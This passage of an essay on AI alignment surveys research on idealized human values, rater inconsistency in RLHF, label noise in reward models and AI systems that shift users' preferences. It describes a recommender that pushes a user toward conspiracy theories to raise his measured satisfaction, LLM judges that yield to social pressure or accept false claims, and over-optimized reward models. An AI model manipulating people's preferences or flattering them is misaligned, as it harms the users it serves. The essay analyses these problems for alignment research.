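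Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The machine would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In his view, spread, muddle and distance make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread means that nobody can predict where a person's reflection would lead. Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

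A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement here is not a majority vote. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky would probably have the machine stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he would not have it fill their lives with cheesecake.

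Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki entry, considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful machine could offer all three at once, find out which the person enjoys most, or let them choose. It could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, and use another method if the prediction depended heavily on how someone explained this to them. Where different people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the machine would generally not intervene. It would stop a paperclip maximizer, because nearly everyone would want that, but it would not choose the world's pizza toppings. The entry still advises against the proposal for a first attempt at advanced AI, partly because terms such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden themselves.

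### What people do when they see an inconsistency

No experiment can give people full information, but researchers can test whether people who see an inconsistency in their choices treat it as a mistake. Savage treated his own choices in the Allais paradox as a mistake, because he decided that lottery tickets with the same prize under both gambles should not affect his choice between them. Economists call this the independence axiom. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the paradox, showed them an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the axiom. The sample was small, and no money was at stake.

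A recent experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 violated the axiom. Each person then read an argument against their choices. Of the 60, 32 switched to obeying the axiom, but 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it, leaving 61 violations. The first violations were split fairly evenly between the pattern that the economist Maurice Allais defended and its opposite, which has no well-known defence. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 the opposite one. The arguments seem to have removed many choices that nobody had a reason for, without leading people to accept the axiom. But each person read only one side, so the result may partly show how easily a single argument moves people.

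In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) described six axioms and asked people which ones they wanted their choices to satisfy. They also offered six control rules, each the opposite of an axiom, to catch people who would endorse anything. A rule that someone endorsed could later replace their own choice and determine their payment. They report that people endorsed the axioms 85% of the time and the control rules 10% of the time, and that 60% endorsed all six axioms.

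In a study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people first said which rules of choice they endorsed. They then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices conflicted with those rules, and could revise either. Eighty-three percent had endorsed the independence axiom, and three-quarters of them violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 16% gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

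The order in which people encounter a rule and the choice it applies to may explain part of the difference from Slovic and Tversky's result. Someone who endorses a rule before seeing what it requires may later feel bound by it, while someone who first meets the rule as a criticism of a choice they like may reject it. Neither order is clearly the right way to reflect, and philosophers face the same problem when a principle conflicts with a verdict about a particular case.

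Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. If people regard violations of an axiom as mistakes, they should revise their choices to fit it more often than to fit a control rule. They did so for only two axioms. One was transitivity, which forbids circular preferences like those about pizza. The other holds that a choice between two options should not change because a third becomes available. Bayle and colleagues then tested the second axiom on 451 new people and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller.

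They found no reliable sign of the same response for the other four axioms, including independence. This is weak evidence that people reject them. The original laboratory sample had 110 people, so only about a dozen would have endorsed each control rule. One of the four axioms forbids choosing a gamble that is plainly worse than another, and all 86 people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment obeyed it when the comparison was easy. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms, even with help. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether violations are mistakes or intentional.

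Thinking harder may make some judgments worse. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who analysed why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams gave ratings further from those of trained tasters than students who simply rated the jams did. They suggested that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. But a student who disagrees with the tasters may not be mistaken about which jam they like, so the result is better evidence that analysis changes preferences than that it makes them worse.

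### Which way of reflecting to trust

Carlsmith doubts that any one way of reflecting deserves the authority that these theories give it. If a machine's goal is written down in one place, its makers can give it new knowledge and check that the goal hasn't changed. But people's wants, beliefs and habits are mixed together, and reflection is supposed to produce a consistent set of values from them. If a person's true values are defined as whatever the right procedure produces, nobody can reject that procedure on the grounds that it changes them.

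A mind with full information would hardly resemble a person, even though full information looks like the safest requirement. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors. It can only describe these patterns as a bit like happiness, though not conscious, and it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether this mind has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

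Less exotic information raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel that contains no false claims or bad logic reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may call it brainwashing, while people who have read it will be glad they did. We can't ask which group is closer to the truth, as we could with an ordinary belief, because under the theories Carlsmith is criticizing, there is no independent truth about values. A bias is a departure from some standard, and in these theories reflection sets the standard, so we can't choose the right kind of reflection by asking which kind removes bias.

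The person's own views about how to reflect may not settle the matter, because these can also conflict or rest on mistakes. Letting the idealized person choose the procedure doesn't help, because almost any procedure would produce someone who approves of it. Brainwashing that made someone want only paperclips could easily make them approve of the brainwashing as well.

Carlsmith accepts that the possible versions of a person may still agree on a lot. Probably few versions of him would want to spend everything on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake whichever version he trusted. This supports the cautious part of Yudkowsky's proposal, since a veto needs agreement only about what to avoid. Where the versions disagree, Carlsmith treats imagined ideal selves as advisors and thinks people must partly choose their values rather than discover them. One reader added that people unsure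 of their values have much to gain from open-ended reflection, while people with firm convictions risk losing something they already care about.

### Whether people would end up with the same values

Even if reflection gave each person a definite set of values, those sets might differ from person to person. Carlsmith calls the strong form of this claim "extremely non-convergent reflection". On this view, we should expect two people whose desires and convictions differ only slightly to endorse at least somewhat different values after reflection. Fragility concerns a later step, when something optimizes the future for one of those sets of values.

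Whether people's values converge after reflection is a separate question from whether those values are fragile. Suppose two people have 100 units to divide between goods x and y. After reflection, one values each unit of x at 0.51 and each unit of y at 0.49, while the other has the opposite weights. Their values have not converged, and each would put all 100 units into a different good. But each would rate the other's ideal world at 49 out of a possible 51, so neither would lose much if the other's values prevailed. Now suppose that everyone converges on valuing √(xy). No one would lose anything if another person's values prevailed, but a machine that maximized 0.51x + 0.49y would put all 100 units into x and leave them with nothing of value.

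If both claims are true, small differences between people become dangerous. Two friends might start with nearly the same mild dislike of illusions. After years of thought, one decides that only real achievements matter, and the other that the experience of achievement is enough. With unlimited power, the second might fill the universe with blissful simulated lives, which the first would consider almost worthless. A machine that acted only where their wishes agreed could do little beyond preventing futures they both rejected.

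Carlsmith calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these are similar enough to produce convergence. He also applies Soares and Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to humans. Soares expects the first advanced AI systems to be tangles of conflicting drives, whose eventual goals will depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions help correct false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects a consistent set of goals in this way. Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangled too, and that their goals get no such correction either.

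### If evolution distorted people's values

Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why people want so many different things. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask whether the same history is a reason to distrust what people want. Their analogy is learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia because you took a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill, because selection shaped people's values according to how those values affected reproduction, and knowing what is truly valuable need not have helped anyone reproduce.

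Some of these arguments challenge all moral values, while others challenge particular ones, such as retribution or a preference for one's own species. If favouring humans is only a by-product of our ancestors' loyalty to their own group, a machine that matched people's present preferences perfectly might treat animals or conscious AI systems terribly. Nothing would be lost by the standards of those preferences, so this danger is separate from fragility and comes from the values being copied.

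The most sweeping version leaves no obvious remedy. Developers could tell the machine to follow whatever morality is true, but evolution also produced the judgment that it should do so. A common reply is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as facts about etiquette do, so evolution can't have led people away from them. Dale and Saad think this reply offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose right and wrong are whatever people would accept after reflection, and people would stop believing it is always wrong to waste food if they knew how the belief evolved. Evidence about its evolution would then count against the belief, even though morality depended entirely on attitudes.

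Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial, and they don't assume that any of them succeeds. They worry that a capable AI system might encounter such an argument and change its values. People could later correct a system that ignored a sound argument, but one that accepted a bad argument might give up the value that had kept it safe. They would therefore rather the system changed too little than too much. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

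### Whether reflection makes values simpler

Reflection could shorten the description of human values by removing quirks such as Fred's wish to kill Steve, the effects of anchors, and perhaps some of the desires left over from evolution. But it could also lengthen the description, because learning can give people new things to want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who studies a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The scientist wants to know whether a large random grid could end up with every cell off. The hunter-gatherer can't want to know this, because he lacks the concepts.

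Debunking arguments might persuade people to drop a value, or make them less sure of their own moral views and so more willing to give weight to views they had dismissed.

How much people simplify their values depends partly on how much they value simplicity. Scientists have a reason to prefer simple theories if the truth is often simple. Carlsmith asks why someone who thinks there is no independent truth about values should bring that preference to ethics. A person who likes elegant principles may give up the intuitions that conflict with them, while a person who trusts those intuitions will add exceptions to the principles.

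If reflection is a fixed procedure applied to a person's mind and a body of facts, its result can't take much longer to describe than the mind, the facts and the procedure together, because running the procedure would reproduce the result. Such a description would be impractical to use, like the program that reruns evolution, but it shows that any substantial length reflection adds must come from the facts or the procedure.

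The order in which the person learns the facts may also matter. Twenty books can be read in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, so recording which one someone followed takes 61 bits, about as much as eight letters of plain text. Including the order adds almost nothing to the length of the description, but the order could determine whether the person ends up an altruist or an egoist.

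## Training AI on unstable preferences

RLHF trains a system on the judgments people make at the time, not those they would make after long reflection, so any instability in the judgments can affect the goal the system learns.

### From comparisons to scores

In the usual procedure, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then fit the reward model's scores to these choices, using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater picks A is

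P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and at 2 points higher it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if raters pick A three times out of four, A ends up scoring about 1.1 points higher than B.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they depend only on how close the two scores are.

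Random errors in recorded choices shrink the gap between two answers' scores, while systematic errors can create a gap where none should exist. Suppose answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, so raters choose it 88% of the time. If a software fault reverses 20% of the recorded choices at random, A wins only 73% of the time and the reward model's estimated lead falls to 1, but A still ranks first. Now suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time because length looks like effort. The reward model then gives the longer answer a lead of 0.4, and collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

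### How often raters contradict themselves

Few projects ask a rater the same question twice. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where they had first called one answer only slightly better. People in the kidney studies were also least consistent on close choices.

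If each rater has a usual answer and departs from it at random, 68% agreement means raters depart from it in about 20% of choices. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and some raters who changed their answers may only have moved to "about the same".

Some judgments are much steadier. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were, then scored the same pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Similarity is easier to see than quality, and judging it doesn't require raters to decide what matters.

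Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful a request is. In PRISM, when one person had scored two near-identical answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. An appendix gives 55% for a far larger set of pairs, and the researchers don't explain the difference. In PluriHarms, the corresponding figure was 36%, but the paired requests were similar rather than near-identical.

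The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer from the same chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four kinds, partly using the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion.

| Kind of response | Example | One rater's scores | Cases |
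|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

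Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, repair the task where it confuses people, and train on the genuine preferences. But no one can tell from the scores alone which kind a response is. They called a response a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reason to care about the content, and they acknowledge that others might classify some cases differently. Because they selected only contradictory scores, the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

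In PluriHarms, rewording a request sometimes greatly changed the harm rating a person gave it. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. For the reactor pair, the average rating also fell, from 80 to 65, so a reward model trained on these ratings would learn the effect of the wording. For a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave the two versions very different ratings, but these changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

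### Whether removing inconsistent raters helps

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and moves the mean rating by 13.2 points out of 100. However, the 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by half as much, or 6.6 points. In simulations with panels of five raters, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The researchers don't say how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

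Inconsistency here means how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as privacy, divided by how much they would vary across randomly chosen requests. Someone who considers one privacy request dangerous and another harmless therefore looks inconsistent, even if the requests really do differ. People with high inconsistency scores also gave lower harm ratings on average, so removing them leaves a stricter panel. The result shows that the choice of raters can change what a system learns to refuse. It is weaker evidence that the excluded people had no real opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

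Pooled judgments can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) split people's ratings of ad placement in chatbot answers into random halves, which agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. However, a bias that most raters share would appear in both halves.

Some disagreement between raters also reflects real differences in their views. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports that predictions adapted to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. This would be impossible if people rated at random. However, all the raters lived in the United States, and they judged requests rather than a chatbot's answers.

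### Swapping answers after the choice

In the choice blindness experiment, people defended choosing a face they had not chosen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this experiment to RLHF rating. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

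The 91% figure does not mean that any labels are wrong, because each person had already chosen before the swap, and an ordinary project would have recorded that choice. The page also hid the other answer, so raters could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read. Many did remember something, since their reasons fitted the answer they had really chosen in 34.5% of the swapped trials and the substitute in 21%. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it."

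The experiment suggests that raters often hold their choices only weakly, and that their written reasons are a poor way to check those choices. To find out how many labels are unstable, researchers would have to ask people to choose again, which Wu leaves for later work.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic, after reversing some of the labels at random. The reward signal (how much higher the preferred answer scores than the rejected one, on average) halved with 16.3% of labels reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% reversed for one with 2 billion. Accuracy (how often the preferred answer scores higher) hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 with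 30%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing 20% of labels at random halves a lead of 2 without changing which answer is ahead, which explains most of this result. The result is also less alarming than it sounds, because if every lead shrank by the same proportion, the reward model would still pick the same answer as the best. Harm comes from changes in the ranking, which are more likely between answers that were already close.

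Wu tested this by having each reward model choose among up to 64 answers to the same prompt and judging the choices by the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%, where the labels are random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress, as in reward-model over-optimization.

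Errors do more damage when they fall on close comparisons. In Wu's test, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. Close comparisons are also where raters change their minds most often. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and people with no preference would reverse only about half, so the test exaggerates the effect of ordinary indecision.

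Unstable labels also limit how much a reward model can learn about complicated values. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so 160,800 comparisons supply at most about 20 kilobytes. If 20% of the labels are randomly wrong, the limit falls to about 5.6 kilobytes. A full description of human values would probably be far longer, so most of the information would have to come from the text developers first trained the model on. Unstable labels therefore make complexity a bigger practical problem, but they are not evidence that human values are complex.

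These experiments provide even less evidence about fragility. A bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, gives the system a slightly wrong goal, but choosing an overlong answer from 64 candidates does little harm. Studies of raters can't show what the same error would do in a far more powerful system.

### Ways to correct for bias

One remedy is to give less weight to choices that look biased. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) multiply the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by β, a number for how rational the rater is. If β is close to 0, the choice is almost a coin toss and reveals little about the scores. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a known bias, and lower β when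 the estimate is high.

For example, suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With equal weights, the biased answer scores higher. If β is 0.1 for each biased choice and 0.9 for the correct one, the three biased choices have a combined initial effect of 0.3 on the scores, against 0.9 for the correct choice, so the correct answer ends up scoring higher. Changing β equally for all four choices would not help, because it only rescales the scores.

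Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about cognitive biases. In one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A system trained in the usual way answered under 2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.6% when trained with their method and 42.4% for the same system without this training.

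The improvement depended on the judging model's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For four kinds where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The method therefore works largely by trusting the judge over most of the raters. This is reasonable in Linda's case because probability theory determines the answer. No such theory determines how a chatbot should discuss Kanye West, so labelling one choice biased would require the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences behind their biased ones, and they acknowledge that letting a model decide when to discount what people say risks paternalism.

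Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that developers should rely less on observed choices and align systems with explicit principles where they can, because people are fairly good at stating rational principles and rather bad at following them. This avoids copying every mistake people make, but axioms of rational choice mainly require consistency, so a system could satisfy them all while consistently preferring useless answers. Principles with more content, such as "be helpful", bring back the problem of what people mean by the words.

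Developers can also improve the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items, rewording some and reversing the order of others. Survey researchers have found that offering "I don't know" dramatically changes the distribution of answers, so it might help to let raters say that they have no preference. Wu proposes asking raters how confident they are, or having them state their criteria before choosing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better. This gives cleaner data but little information about close choices, where a system may most need guidance. Consistency checks also won't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else.

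### Replacing the raters with models

Language models have these problems too, although they can rate answers cheaply and don't get tired. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found inconsistent feedback from every model it tested. Wu later tested 15 models by letting each choose an answer and then calmly telling it that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost never accepted the false statement, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their earlier reasons to reject it. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

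Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen but added that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. The 13 models with valid results gave in at a median rate of 91%. A developer can avoid this by not pressuring the judge, but other influences are harder to remove. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) had models judge as if they were particular people. In one case, rewording the description of the person raised from 49% to 73% the share of judgments that changed with the order of the answers. Judgments repeated under the same description were largely stable, so repeatable judgments can still depend on irrelevant wording.

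### When the system changes the preferences

Even if people's preferences could be measured perfectly, an AI system built to satisfy those preferences could also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the system does.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him want more. The first scores −100 because he doesn't yet like them, and each later one scores +100 because by then he does. The total returns to zero after two steps and reaches 800 after ten. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore show him conspiracy theories and so change his preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained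 to maximize clicks over time have this kind of incentive. Measuring Bob's preferences more accurately would not remove it, since the system scores higher by changing them.

Using Bob's initial preferences throughout avoids that incentive but can lock those preferences in. If he already believes conspiracy theories when training starts, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user approves of at the beginning. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

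They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Some reward influence that the person may not want, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The numbers also can't show which influence is legitimate, because the figures in Bob's example could also describe someone who at first dislikes being pushed towards something good and is later glad of it.

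A system's influence on people's preferences bears on fragility more directly than unreliable ratings do. The fragility claim is about how a system's goal compares with human values, so a system that changes those values also changes the standard for judging its goal. After enough influence, the system's goal could match Bob's preferences exactly and the result could still be terrible by the standards he started with.

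Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how. They divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being without creating too much conflict between these layers, manipulating the person, or leading them to a life they would reject in hindsight. For example, a system that helped someone work longer hours to earn more for their family should detect if those hours were harming the family.

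Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure the conflict or how much of it to allow. The requirement about looking back is also easy to satisfy through manipulation, because it relies on the person's final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of everything that had made him one. The limits on manipulation therefore have to protect him, and someone must define them without relying on his later approval.
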